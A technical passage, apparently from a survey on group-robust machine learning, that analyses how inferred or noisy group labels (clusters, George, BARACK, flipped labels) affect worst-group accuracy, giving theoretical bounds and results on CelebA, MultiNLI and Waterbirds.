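Here $p_{\mathrm{train}}(g)$ is the group's share of the training data, $n_g$ is its size and $N$ is the size of the whole training set. A group can receive at most $1/\alpha$ times its natural weight, and an example at most $1/\beta$ times its even share of the group. In practice, the algorithm sorts each group's examples by loss and gives the maximum weight to those with the highest loss and the minimum to the rest. It updates the group weights at every step but the example weights much less often, usually once per epoch. Because no example's weight can fall below $1/N$, a smaller fraction of a large group gets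 the maximum weight. With $\beta=0.1$, the fraction is almost 10% for a very small group and about 5% for a group with half the data.

Zhou and colleagues tested GC-DRO on CelebA with two groups designed to conflict. One contained all the blond women, an equal number of non-blond women and most of the non-blond men. The other contained all 1,387 blond men, an equal number of non-blond men and 48,749 non-blond women. Blond men make up 2.7% of the second group, so raising the group's weight mainly gives more weight to non-blond women. With $\beta=0.1$, GC-DRO can give ten times the normal weight to about 3,600 examples in that group. If these include all the blond men, blond men's share of the group's weight rises to 27%.

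The table gives worst-group accuracy on this partition and three others. On MultiNLI, Zhou and colleagues again designed conflicting groups. They also used tweets labeled hateful, abusive, spam or normal, where the spurious attribute is the writer's dialect, as predicted by a classifier. They divided the tweets once by dialect alone and once by using k-means to form eight clusters from numerical representations of the text. The Group DRO results are for the better of two versions they ran.

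| Partition | ERM | Group DRO | GC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, conflicting groups | 40.1% | 46.0% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI, conflicting groups | 70.8% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Tweets, dialect groups | 34.3% | 36.2% | 48.4% |
| Tweets, k-means clusters | 34.3% | 34.5% | 45.1% |

On MultiNLI, the training weights show why the methods differ. GC-DRO gave more weight to sentence pairs that contained negation but were not contradictions, which break the shortcut of predicting contradiction from negation. Group DRO put most of its weight on the large group without negation.

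The large advantage on CelebA would probably not carry over to clusters formed within each class. The designed groups mix class labels, but the group with the blond men contains no blond women, so splitting it by class would isolate the blond men and let Group DRO raise their weight directly. Splitting by class would also recover the true groups in the MultiNLI and dialect partitions. Clustering within each class therefore avoids this conflict, although the clusters can still mix majority and minority examples.

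The k-means result is closer to what happens when nobody knows the groups. With these clusters, Group DRO did barely better than ERM, whereas with the true groups it reached 56.8%. GC-DRO closed about half of that gap, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Its average accuracy was also lower than ERM's, at 70.7% compared with 79.7%. Zhou and colleagues don't report how well the clusters matched the true groups, so the result doesn't show how pure the clusters must be for GC-DRO to help. They also selected their models using true groups in the validation data.

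GC-DRO depends less on cluster quality because it relies on the loss of each example. It works to the extent that the examples with the highest loss in a cluster belong to the minority, but mislabelled examples also have high losses.

A reference set can also provide guidance. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds for a reweighting method that used no group labels in training or model selection, compared with 90.9% for its standard version. The version without group labels used the full validation set, with class labels, as its reference. That set is much more balanced than the training data because Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background when they built it. Even without group labels, the reference therefore contained information about the right balance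 between groups that a validation set drawn from the skewed training data would not provide.

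## What theorems guarantee when groups are inferred with error

A model can do well on every cluster and still do badly on a true group, because the group may be only a small part of each cluster that contains it. The clusters' precision and recall for that group limit how badly the model can do on it. This limit follows from elementary probability and holds however the model was trained.

### A bound from precision and recall

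Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. The simplest case is a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss an error rate. For each cluster $C_j$, let $e_j$ be the error, $p_j=P(M\mid C_j)$ the minority precision and $r_j=P(C_j\mid M)$ the minority recall. The minority's error $e_M$ then satisfies

$$e_M\le\sum_j r_j\,\min\left(1,\frac{e_j}{p_j}\right)$$

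To prove this, let $e_{M,j}$ be the minority's error rate inside cluster $j$. Averaging over the clusters gives $e_M=\sum_j r_j e_{M,j}$. Within a cluster, the minority images contribute $p_j e_{M,j}$ to the cluster's error, and the other images contribute at least zero, so $p_j e_{M,j}\le e_j$. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, $e_{M,j}\le\min(1,e_j/p_j)$. Substituting this into the sum gives the bound. The same proof works for every other true group.

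With the broad split, a model could have an error of 5% in both clusters. Minority images make up a third of the smaller cluster, so if all the errors in that cluster were on minority images, the model would get 15% of them wrong. In the larger cluster, the model could get all three minority images wrong. The bound is therefore 0.94 × 15% + 0.06 × 100%, or about 20%. The table compares this with other clusterings, again at 5% error in every cluster. The CelebA rows use the thresholds for George's best cluster of blond men.

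| Clustering | Minority precision | Minority recall | Highest possible minority error | Effective minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cluster | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Broad split | 33% | 94% | 20% | 16.8% |
| Narrow split | 93% | 28% | 74% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, standard features | 14% | 88% | 43% | 7.6% |
| CelebA, BiT features | 93% | 68% | 36% | 47.5% |

The two guarantees for CelebA are close, although George's measured worst-group accuracy was 53.7% with standard features and 87.3% with BiT features. With standard features, the error on blond men in the matching cluster could be as high as 36%, and the 12% of blond men in other clusters could all be misclassified. With BiT features, the error in the matching cluster is at most about 5%, but 32% of blond men are in other clusters.

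If every minority image outside the matching cluster counts as an error, the guaranteed accuracy is $r(1-e/p)$, where $r$ is recall, $p$ is precision and $e$ is the cluster's error. This guarantee cannot exceed recall, and raising precision adds little to it once $p$ is well above $e$. But the training gain depends mostly on precision, which is why the table ranks the broad and narrow splits in opposite orders for the guarantee and the gain.

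The 5% error is hypothetical, and George did not reach it on CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues report an accuracy on the worst cluster of 70.8% with standard features and 83.3% with BiT features. If precision and recall were the same on test images as in training, the 29% error with standard features would make the guarantee empty, and the 17% error with BiT features would still allow 44% of blond men to be misclassified, compared with the measured 13%. Better clusters can therefore strengthen a guarantee indirectly, by making a low cluster error easier to reach.

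If every cluster has the same error $e$, and $e$ is below every $p_j$, the bound is $e/m$ regardless of how the class is clustered, where $m$ is the minority's share of the class. This is because $r_j/p_j$ equals the cluster's share of the class divided by $m$, and the clusters' shares add up to one. At 1% error, the bound for blond men is 17.5% with either set of clusters or with no clustering. A partition improves on $e/m$ only if some cluster's error exceeds its minority precision.

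The bound is the tightest possible given only the clusters' errors and compositions. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study an auditor who has two datasets. One contains a model's decisions and a proxy for race, such as location, and the other contains the proxy and race itself. The auditor knows how often each decision and each race occurs at each proxy value, but not how decisions and race are related there. Clusters can be treated as the proxy, and errors as the decisions.

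Two events can occur together with a probability as high as the smaller of their separate probabilities. Within a cluster, the errors and the minority can therefore overlap by as much as $\min(e_j,p_j)$, which the bound allows. Kallus and colleagues prove that such extremes are attainable and that more data cannot rule them out. The disparity between two groups has a unique value only if each proxy value determines either the group or the outcome. In the paper's experiments, location and income left a wide range of possible disparities, while genetic proxies for race left a narrow one.

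Assuming that errors are independent of group membership within every cluster removes the uncertainty. The minority's error is then $\sum_j r_j e_j$, or 5% in every row of the table. This assumption is implausible when there are spurious correlations, because a model tends to misclassify the images where the shortcut fails.

### A bound from the distance between distributions

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses total variation distance to measure the gap between the distributions of examples in the true and inferred groups. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

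Their theorem concerns constraints on the average of some function $h$ over each group, where $h$ varies by at most 1 between examples. Let $G$ be the true group and $\hat G$ the inferred one. If the total variation distance between the true and inferred versions of group $j$ is at most $\gamma_j$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid \hat G=j]\le 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[h\mid G=j]\le\gamma_j$$

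The proof uses the fact that the average of such a function differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. The theorem applies to accuracy when $h$ is the 0–1 loss minus a target error. If a model meets the target on the inferred group, its error on the true group exceeds the target by at most $\gamma_j$. The theorem is tight over all functions $h$ that satisfy the condition.

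Measuring $\gamma_j$ directly would require knowing the true group's distribution. A lemma by Wang and colleagues replaces it with an error rate that a small labelled sample can estimate:

$$P(G=j)=P(\hat G=j)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{TV}_j\le P(\hat G\ne G\mid G=j)$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}_j$ is the total variation distance for group $j$. The right-hand side is the share of the true group that the inferred group misses, or one minus recall. The condition on the left requires the two groups to be the same size, so precision equals recall.

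Clusters often break this condition. At the thresholds, the standard CelebA cluster is about six times as large as the true group, blond men. It misses 12% of them, so if we ignored the condition, we would put the distance at 0.12 or less. But about 86% of the cluster's images show women, who are absent from the true group. Gender is usually visible in a portrait, so the actual distance is close to 0.86.

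When the cluster and the group differ in size, the distance is at most $1-\min(p,r)$. The images they share make up a fraction $p$ of the cluster and $r$ of the group, so the two distributions overlap by at least the smaller fraction. At 5% cluster error, adding this distance gives a maximum error of 91% with standard features and 37% with BiT features, compared with 43% and 36% from precision and recall. The gap is large for the standard cluster because the total variation bound ignores how few errors the cluster contains. Most of the women in it could be classified correctly, but those correct predictions are not evidence that the men are classified correctly.

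Wang and colleagues also propose two ways to train a model that meets the constraints on the true groups without the extra $\gamma_j$. The first enforces each constraint on every distribution within $\gamma_j$ of the inferred group. They warn that this can be too conservative unless $\gamma_j$ is small. A distance of 0.86 would allow almost any reweighting of the data. The second, which builds on Kallus and colleagues, uses a small dataset with both kinds of group label to estimate the make-up of each inferred group. It then enforces the constraints under every division of the examples consistent with that make-up.

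### George's theorem

Neither bound shows when clustering will produce accurate groups. Sohoni and colleagues address this with a theorem about George, in which the groups come from a statistical model of the data. They assume that each true group's examples follow a Gaussian distribution in some feature space and that no two groups have the same distribution.

One of their examples shows why the group labels matter in such data. Each class has a majority and a minority group, and only the second of two features defines the class. The positive majority is centred at (4, 4) and the positive minority at (−4, 2), while the negative class is the mirror image. As the minorities become rarer, ERM with a linear model comes to weight both features equally. The centre of the positive minority then gets a negative score, proportional to −4 + 2, so the model misclassifies it. Worst-group accuracy approaches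 zero for ERM and one for Group DRO with true groups.

The theorem uses soft assignments, in which one image can count partly towards several groups. For group $c$ in class $S(c)$, an image $x$ has the weight

$$w(x,c)=\frac{p(x\mid z=c)}{p(x\mid y=S(c))}$$

where $z$ is the true group and $y$ the class. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the image belongs to the group, divided by the group's share of the class. Suppose an image is equally likely to come from a 5% minority and from the majority. Its weight is 0.5/0.05 = 10 in the minority's average loss and 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 in the majority's.

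Lemma 1 states that the weighted average loss over the whole class, $\tilde R_c$, is an unbiased estimate of the group's average loss, $R_c$. Multiplying the class density by the weight cancels the weight's denominator and leaves the group density. The difference between the two averages shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Unlimited data would therefore remove the uncertainty about the group's loss, even if individual labels remained uncertain.

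The lemma requires the true distributions, which George has to estimate. The proof of Theorem 1 deals with this in several steps:

1. An existing algorithm for Gaussian mixtures estimates the distribution of each class. Given the correct number of groups, its total variation error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.
2. If two mixtures are close enough, their individual Gaussians must also be close, up to the order in which they are listed. The estimated groups therefore approach the true ones.
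3. If every estimated distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the estimated group losses are off by at most $3B\varepsilon/\hat\pi_{\min}$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Here $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\hat\pi_{\min}$ is the estimated share of the rarest group.
4. When the loss and the model are sufficiently smooth and the parameters have limited size, this accuracy holds for all candidate models at once. Minimizing the estimated worst-group loss then nearly minimizes the true one.

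The resulting model $\hat f$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$R_{\mathrm{robust}}(\hat f)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R_{\mathrm{robust}}(f)\le\tilde O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{robust}}$ is the worst-group loss, $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate models and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Group DRO with true labels has the same rate, so under these assumptions the missing labels do not slow convergence. They can still make the error much larger at a given sample size, because the rate leaves out constants that depend on the data. On Waterbirds, the rarest group has 1.2% of the images. If the maximum loss is 1, a distribution error of 1% would make the main term in the third step about 2.6, which is more than the maximum loss, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The proof also allows using the group's 5% share of its class, which still gives 0.6.

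The assumption most likely to fail is that George has the right feature space. The theorem assumes features in which the groups are Gaussian, but George clusters whatever features its first network learns. Sohoni and colleagues call accurate estimation of the distributions a strong requirement that is hard to ensure in practice. On U-MNIST, a small convolutional network learned features that separated the digits clearly, but a fully connected network's features separated them much less well. BiT features worked well on CelebA but less well elsewhere, which also suggests that the right feature space is hard to ensure.

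The experiments also used hard clusters, because these worked better in preliminary tests, so the theorem does not cover the version of George that produced the published results. Hard assignments can be inaccurate even when the distributions are known exactly. Suppose one feature is Gaussian in both groups, with means two standard deviations apart, and the minority makes up 5% of the class. Even with unlimited data, assigning every image to its more likely group gives a minority cluster with a precision of 71% and a recall of 32%.

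### Guarantees with some group labels

A few true group labels make it possible to train a classifier for the groups instead of clustering. Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, do this and then run Group DRO on the predicted groups. Their main theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the data. If the group classifier's error rate is at most $\rho$ on every true group, the final model's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

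$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\rho}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where $q$ is the rarest group's share of the data. The division by $q$ reflects how easily other groups can swamp a rare one. If 1% of all other Waterbirds images entered the group of water birds on land, 47 wrong images would join about 55 right ones.

The bound is too loose to explain BARACK's own results. With 32 labelled training images per group on Waterbirds, the group classifier had 8.5% error on its worst group, which makes $\rho/q$ about 7. A loss bound of that size is useless, yet the final worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 90.9% for Group DRO with all the true group labels.

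The theory does not show that inferring the missing group labels is better than discarding the unlabelled examples. With $n_L$ labelled examples, and assuming that a perfect group classifier exists, the bound for BARACK becomes $\tilde O(1/(q\sqrt{n_L}))$. The bound for Group DRO on the labelled examples alone is $\tilde O(1/\sqrt{qn_L})$. If the hidden constants are equal, the bound for BARACK is about nine times larger on Waterbirds. In the experiments, however, BARACK always did better than training on the labelled examples alone.

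A stronger result needs an assumption about which examples the group classifier gets wrong. Suppose that, within each true group, an example's loss is independent of its predicted group. The average loss in predicted group $g$ is then

$$(1-a)L_g+aL_{\mathrm{avg}}$$

where $L_g$ is the true group's loss, $L_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average over all the data and $a$ measures how much the groups have mixed. If $a$ is the same for every group, a model with a higher worst-group loss than the ERM solution cannot minimize the largest of these mixtures, because its average loss is also at least as high. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that BARACK's worst-group loss is at most that of the best average-loss model, plus a small sampling error.

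George's standard clusters on Waterbirds and CelebA are unlikely to satisfy the independence assumption. They largely reflect the first network's mistakes, so even within a true group, an image's cluster depends on how hard it was for that network to classify. A second model that had difficulty classifying the same images would violate the assumption.

The *BARACK* paper also covers data in which no classifier could predict the groups perfectly. Here the classifier draws each example's group at random from its predicted probabilities instead of choosing the most likely group. If these probabilities are correct, the examples labelled as group $g$ have the same distribution as the true group. If they are slightly wrong, the earlier bound holds with $\rho$ as the largest total variation error in the probabilities.

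In the example with two Gaussians, random labels of this kind would have a precision and recall of only 36%. The hard clusters are twice as precise, but they distort the minority by keeping only the images farthest from the majority. With unlimited data and any model that uses only this feature, Group DRO would have the same objective with the random labels as with oracle labels. A guarantee can therefore be perfect even when most minority labels are wrong. Random labels have less of an advantage on datasets such as Waterbirds, where the full image usually makes the background obvious and the correct probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

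*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) proposes Worst-off DRO, which considers every assignment of group labels that agrees with the known labels and gives each group roughly the right share of the data. It trains on the assignment with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, the training objective is never lower than the true Group DRO objective, so a low value means the true objective is also low. Lokhande and colleagues point out that George's objective has no such guarantee.

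The reliability of this guarantee depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the error allowed in the group shares. According to the paper, with $N$ examples and known population shares, the true assignment is among those the method considers with probability at least $1-2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For a dataset the size of Waterbirds and a tolerance of two percentage points, the bound is about 96%. But that tolerance is larger than the rarest group's share of the data, so the method would have to consider assignments in which the group is empty or almost three times its real size. Estimating the shares from a labelled sample adds further uncertainty and requires the labels to be missing at random. According to the *BARACK* paper, Worst-off DRO had substantially lower worst-group performance than methods that infer the labels, though it still beat ERM.

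A more recent guarantee concerns bias in a model's predicted probabilities. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, consider a model $f$ that predicts the probability of a binary label $Y$. For a group indicator $g$, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, they measure bias as $\mathrm{AE}(f,g)=|\mathbb{E}[g(f-Y)]|$. If $\hat g$ is a proxy for the group, then

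$$\mathrm{AE}(f,g)\le \mathrm{AE}(f,\hat g)+\min\left(\mathrm{err}(\hat g),\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(f)\,\mathrm{err}(\hat g)}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(\hat g)$ is the share of all examples that the proxy misclassifies, and $\mathrm{MSE}(f)$ is the model's mean squared error. The square root is the smaller term when the model predicts $Y$ better than the proxy predicts the group. An accurate model has little total error, so little of it can fall in any group, however poor the proxy is. Bharti and colleagues also show that correcting the model's bias on the proxy groups can lower the bound.

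This result gives very different bounds for George's two blond-men clusters. At the thresholds, the standard cluster puts 4.7% of all training images on the wrong side and the BiT cluster 0.3%. Blond men are only 0.85% of the images, so dividing the bound by 0.0085 gives a bound on the average bias per blond man. With the standard cluster, this is above 1 unless the model is extremely accurate. With the BiT cluster, the proxy error adds at most 37 percentage points to the possible bias. However, low bias does not guarantee high accuracy, because predictions too high for some members can cancel predictions too low for others.

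### Groups left off the list

The results so far assume that every true group has an inferred counterpart. Group DRO may offer no protection to a group without one. Suppose someone trains on only three of the four true groups in Waterbirds, leaving out land birds on water. The model could classify every bird on water as a water bird and use the bird's features only when the background is land. It would make no errors on the three included groups but misclassify every land bird on water.

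Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any division of the population into two or more groups includes at least one group for which the following holds. If that group is omitted, either the ERM model already minimizes the worst loss over the remaining groups, so Group DRO gains nothing on that objective, or some Group DRO solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than ERM does.

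With two groups, if training considers only one and achieves a lower loss on it than ERM, the loss on the other must be higher than under ERM, because ERM minimizes the average loss. With more groups, the proposition establishes only that a vulnerable group exists. Gourabathina and colleagues stress that omitting a group does not always harm it.

Clustering assigns every training image to an inferred group, so it never omits a true group entirely, but a true group may not have a cluster of its own. If the group makes up 2% of each cluster that contains it, a model can misclassify the whole group and still have an error of only 5% on each of those clusters. The precision and recall bound on the group's error is then 100%, the same as for a group missing from the list.

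### Why the guarantees are not ceilings

All of these bounds limit how badly a model can do, but not how well it can do with inaccurate clusters. The analysis by Kallus and colleagues also gives a lower limit on the minority's error in a cluster, $\max(0,(e_j+p_j-1)/p_j)$. This is above zero only if the cluster contains more errors than majority images, so that some errors must fall on the minority. At 5% cluster error, it is zero for both of George's blond-men clusters. Even when positive, it applies to a model whose cluster errors are already known and does not limit what training with those clusters could achieve.

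No ceiling based on purity or recall can hold for every dataset and training method. A model that learns to recognize the birds themselves will do well on all four Waterbirds groups, even if each class forms a single cluster. The 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reached with ERM shows that training can achieve much of this without using groups in its objective. Group DRO does not always need accurate labels either, since the random labels in the Gaussian example are mostly wrong for the minority and still give the oracle's objective.

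*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a general negative result. It shows that learning invariant features from data that isn't divided into environments is impossible in general, unless the learner has additional information or makes further assumptions. For instance, if two features each match the label in 90% of examples, the pooled data may not show which relationship will change in other environments. This result rules out a method that works for all data, but a particular method can still find the right feature on a particular dataset. It also doesn't relate the accuracy of the clusters to the resulting worst-group accuracy.

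Proving an upper bound on the robustness gained would require assumptions about the data, the model and how training uses the groups. The exact results for group labels with symmetric random errors rely on such assumptions.

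## Experiments that corrupt known group labels

Comparisons between real clusterings usually change several things at once. For example, switching George to BiT features on CelebA changed the clusters in both classes. A cleaner test is to start from the true group labels, flip the spurious attribute in those labels for a random fraction of the examples, and then train. The images, class labels, network and training method all stay the same, so any change in worst-group accuracy comes from the group labels.

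The flip rate also determines minority precision and recall. If the minority makes up a fraction $m$ of a class and each label flips with probability $\eta$, the examples listed as minority have

$$\mathrm{Recall}=1-\eta,\qquad \mathrm{Precision}=\frac{(1-\eta)m}{(1-\eta)m+\eta(1-m)}$$

Precision is 50% when the fraction of labels flipped, $\eta$, equals the minority's share of the class, $m$. The minority is about 5% of a Waterbirds class, so if just 5% of the group labels were flipped, half of the images labeled as minority would belong to the majority.

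### An exact curve for a Gaussian model

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, derive how worst-group accuracy falls as the label flip rate rises. They study last-layer retraining on group-balanced data, where a trained network's features stay fixed and only a new final layer is fitted.

The model has two equally large classes and two values of the spurious attribute. The two minority groups are also equally large. Each of the four true groups has a symmetric distribution in feature space, such as a Gaussian, and all four have the same covariance. Changing the class shifts the mean by the same amount for either value of the attribute. After scaling by the covariance, this shift is orthogonal to the shift caused by changing the attribute. The final layer is linear and is trained to minimize squared error on unlimited data.

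Under these conditions, subsampling and reweighting (here called downsampling and upweighting) give the same model. A group's contribution to the expected loss is its share of the data times its average loss. Upweighting cancels the share, so every listed group's average loss gets equal weight, as it does under downsampling. This holds for any loss function. It also holds when the group labels are wrong, because both methods balance the same listed groups.

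Upweighting and downsampling can differ when data is limited. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, analyse the Gaussian model with correct labels. With $k$ features, their bound on the squared error of the fitted parameters scales as $k/n$ for upweighting, where $n$ is the number of examples, and as $k/n_{\min}$ for downsampling, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. In their simulations, downsampling had a higher worst-group error than upweighting only when the dataset was very small.

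The next step in the proof finds the true composition of the balanced data. Because the flips are random, the examples listed as minority are a mixture of ordinary minority examples and ordinary majority examples. Balancing changes how much each true group counts but not what its examples look like. Training on the balanced data is therefore equivalent to running ERM on correctly labelled data with a different minority share. In the notation used earlier, that share is the effective minority share $s$:

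$$s=\frac12\left[\frac{(1-\eta)m}{\hat m}+\frac{\eta m}{1-\hat m}\right],\qquad \hat m=(1-\eta)m+\eta(1-m)$$

Here $\hat m$ is the fraction of the class listed as minority. The two terms in brackets are the minority's shares of the two listed groups.

Let $d_c$ be the distance between the means of the two classes and $d_a$ the distance between the means of the two attribute values, both in standard deviations. Worst-group accuracy is then

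$$\mathrm{WGA}=\Phi\left(\frac{d_c^2-c\,d_a^2}{2\sqrt{d_c^2+c^2d_a^2}}\right),\qquad c=\frac{1-2s}{1+s(1-s)d_a^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution when the groups are Gaussian. (The theorem as printed has a different denominator, but this one follows from the proof.) The number $c$ measures how much the classifier relies on the spurious attribute. It is zero when $s$ is one half, and it grows as $s$ falls.

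Stromberg and colleagues illustrate the model with a minority of 4% in each class. Their parameters give $d_c^2=20.8$ and $d_a^2=250$, so the attribute values lie about 3.5 times as far apart as the classes. At a flip rate of 10%, 13.2% of each class is listed as minority, and $s$ is 0.139. This makes $c$ about 0.0234 and the fraction inside $\Phi$ about 1.64, so the worst-group accuracy is 94.9%. The table gives this and other points calculated from the formulas.

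| Flip rate | Minority precision | Minority recall | Effective minority share | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 44.2% | 95% | 22.2% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 27.3% | 90% | 13.9% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 80% | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| 30% | 8.9% | 70% | 5.3% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 50% | 4.0% | 46.4% |

ERM has the same 46.4% accuracy as the last row at every flip rate, because it never uses the attribute labels. At a 50% flip rate the labels are random, so balancing doesn't help, as with random clusters. Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy strictly decreases as the flip rate rises to 50%, unless the true groups are equally large. In that case flips have no effect, because the groups defined by the flipped labels are also equally large and don't need rebalancing.

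Accuracy falls unevenly as more group labels are flipped. Flipping the first 5% cuts the effective minority share by more than half but lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, while going from 20% to 30% lowers it by 17 points. A small share of counterexamples is enough to suppress most of the shortcut here, because the attribute's values are so far apart that relying on it makes the squared error on those examples very large.

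Purity stays constant through nearly all of the decline in worst-group accuracy. As the flip rate rises from 4%, worst-group accuracy drops from 97.7% to 46.4%, while purity remains at 96%, the value it would have if every example were in one cluster.

This result is the nearest thing to a proved ceiling on what inaccurate group labels can achieve, though the ceiling applies only to group balancing. The formula gives the exact accuracy, so balancing in this model can do no better at a given flip rate, but other uses of the same labels can. At a flip rate of 10%, training only on the examples listed as minority would raise the minority's share to 27.3% and worst-group accuracy to 97.9%. Someone who knew the flip rate could instead give the examples listed as majority a small negative weight, about −0.07 for every +1 on the others. The surplus majority examples then cancel out, and with unlimited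 data the model gets back to 98.9%. A correction of this kind works at any flip rate below 50%, so the ceiling does not measure how much information the labels contain.

### Flipped labels on real data

Stromberg and colleagues also flipped attribute labels in five real datasets. They trained a network on each training set, then retrained its last layer on half of the validation data with up to 20% of the attribute labels flipped. They chose settings using the other half, which kept its correct labels. Two of the datasets are new to this report. One consists of handwritten digits in two colours. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and colour matches the class for 90% of digits. The other, CivilComments, contains online comments to classify as toxic or civil, and its spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a minority identity.

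The table shows average worst-group accuracy for upweighting. "Class weights" balances the classes and ignores the attribute. RAD-UW, the paper's own method, infers a minority instead of using the supplied attribute labels.

| Dataset | Correct labels | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Class weights | RAD-UW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 73.9% | 83.5% |
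| MultiNLI | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| Coloured digits | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 81.6% |

Class weighting is the right baseline when the classes differ in size, because balancing the listed groups still balances the classes even if the attribute labels are completely random. In the Gaussian model the classes are already equal in size, so class weighting is the same as ERM. On CelebA it makes a large difference, and retraining without any weights scored 44.3%. Relative to class weighting, flipping 20% of the labels removed about 60% of the benefit of group labels on CelebA.

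On MultiNLI, flipping 10% of the group labels removed nearly 90% of the benefit. The rarity of its minority groups probably explains much of this. Only 2.2% of the entailment examples in the validation data contain negation, so at a 10% flip rate, only about 17% of the examples labeled as part of that group would belong to it. In CelebA's validation data, men make up 6% of the blond class, and the corresponding figure would still be about 20% at a 20% flip rate.

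Wrong labels could still be harmful, even though the rows for Waterbirds and CivilComments are flat. The Waterbirds validation set has half of each class on each background, and the theory predicts no effect in that case. Flipping labels in the original training set, where the minority is 5% of each class, would be a much harder test. On CivilComments, class weights already did as well as correct group labels, so the group labels had no added benefit for corruption to remove.

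Downsampling followed a similar pattern, with more variation between runs. Averaging ten downsampled models raised accuracy on CelebA when the labels were correct, but the averaged model's accuracy still fell from 87.3% to 77.3% at a 20% flip rate.

RAD-UW first trains a last layer with a very strong penalty on the size of its weights, which leaves it only a few features to use. On unbalanced data, these tend to be the spurious ones. Like JTT, RAD-UW then trains again with extra weight on the examples that the first layer misclassified. Training does not use the supplied attribute labels, so flipping them has no effect.

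According to the abstract, RAD-UW beats methods that rely on group labels on several datasets when only 5% of the labels are flipped. But on CelebA, MultiNLI and the coloured digits, where group labels matter most, upweighting, downsampling or both still beat RAD-UW at 5%. RAD-UW overtook both methods at 10% on CelebA and MultiNLI, and at 15% on the digits. It also had a tuning advantage, because its extra weight was chosen using the correctly labelled half of the validation data, while the weights in ordinary upweighting followed from the flipped labels.

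Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, ran a smaller test on labels that their method infers. The method takes image features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and removes the directions that correspond to the class names. It then trains a classifier on what remains and treats the images this classifier gets wrong as the minority. On Waterbirds, the inferred minority had a precision of 44.3% and a recall of 80.4% for the worst group. A second classifier learns to predict the inferred groups, with a correction for their sizes, and adds up the group scores within each class. Its worst-group accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 86.8% when the same procedure used true group labels.

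For the noise test, described in the paper's supplement, they picked a percentage of the training examples at random and gave each a random group label within its class. Worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as the percentage was below 10%. Randomizing 10% of the labels is milder than flipping 10%, because if a class has two groups and both are equally likely, half of the new labels match the old ones and only about 5% change. The Gaussian curve is also nearly flat up to that point. The test seems to have started from inferred labels, in which case it measures the effect of adding random errors to existing ones.

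### Random and systematic errors

Flipping labels at a single rate can't reproduce the errors of many real clusterings, because that rate determines both precision and recall. George's BiT cluster for blond men had precision above 93% and recall above 68%. Symmetric flips that missed 32% of the blond men would move so many women into the group that its precision would be only 11%.

Flipping the two groups' labels at different rates would fix this mismatch, but the errors would still be independent of the image. Clustering errors tend to fall on images to which the network gives similar features. The proof of the Gaussian result fails for such errors because the minority examples in a cluster are not a representative sample of their true group.

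Suppose a class of 1,000 water birds has 50 on land, and the clustering labels 45 of these as minority, along with 95 of the birds on water. Recall is 90% and precision is 32%, which match the averages for 10% random label flips. Balancing the inferred groups gives each image labeled minority about six times the weight of each image labeled majority. Suppose also that five of the 50 birds on land are ducks. With random flips, those five would get about 1.6% of the class's weight on average. If they are the five images the clustering misses, they get only 0.3%, less than the 0.5% they would have without balancing. A model could then keep misclassifying ducks on land, which would lower minority accuracy by up to ten points if ducks are equally common in the test minority.

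The clustering could also be better than its precision suggests, depending on which 95 images are misplaced. With random flips, they are typical birds on water, and a rule that used only the background would be right on about 84% of the balanced data. If the water looked like land in all 95, the rule would get them wrong and be right on only about half of the balanced data, nearly the same as with perfect labels. The confusion matrix, which counts how many examples of each true group end up in each listed group, is the same in all of these cases, and so are purity and ARI.

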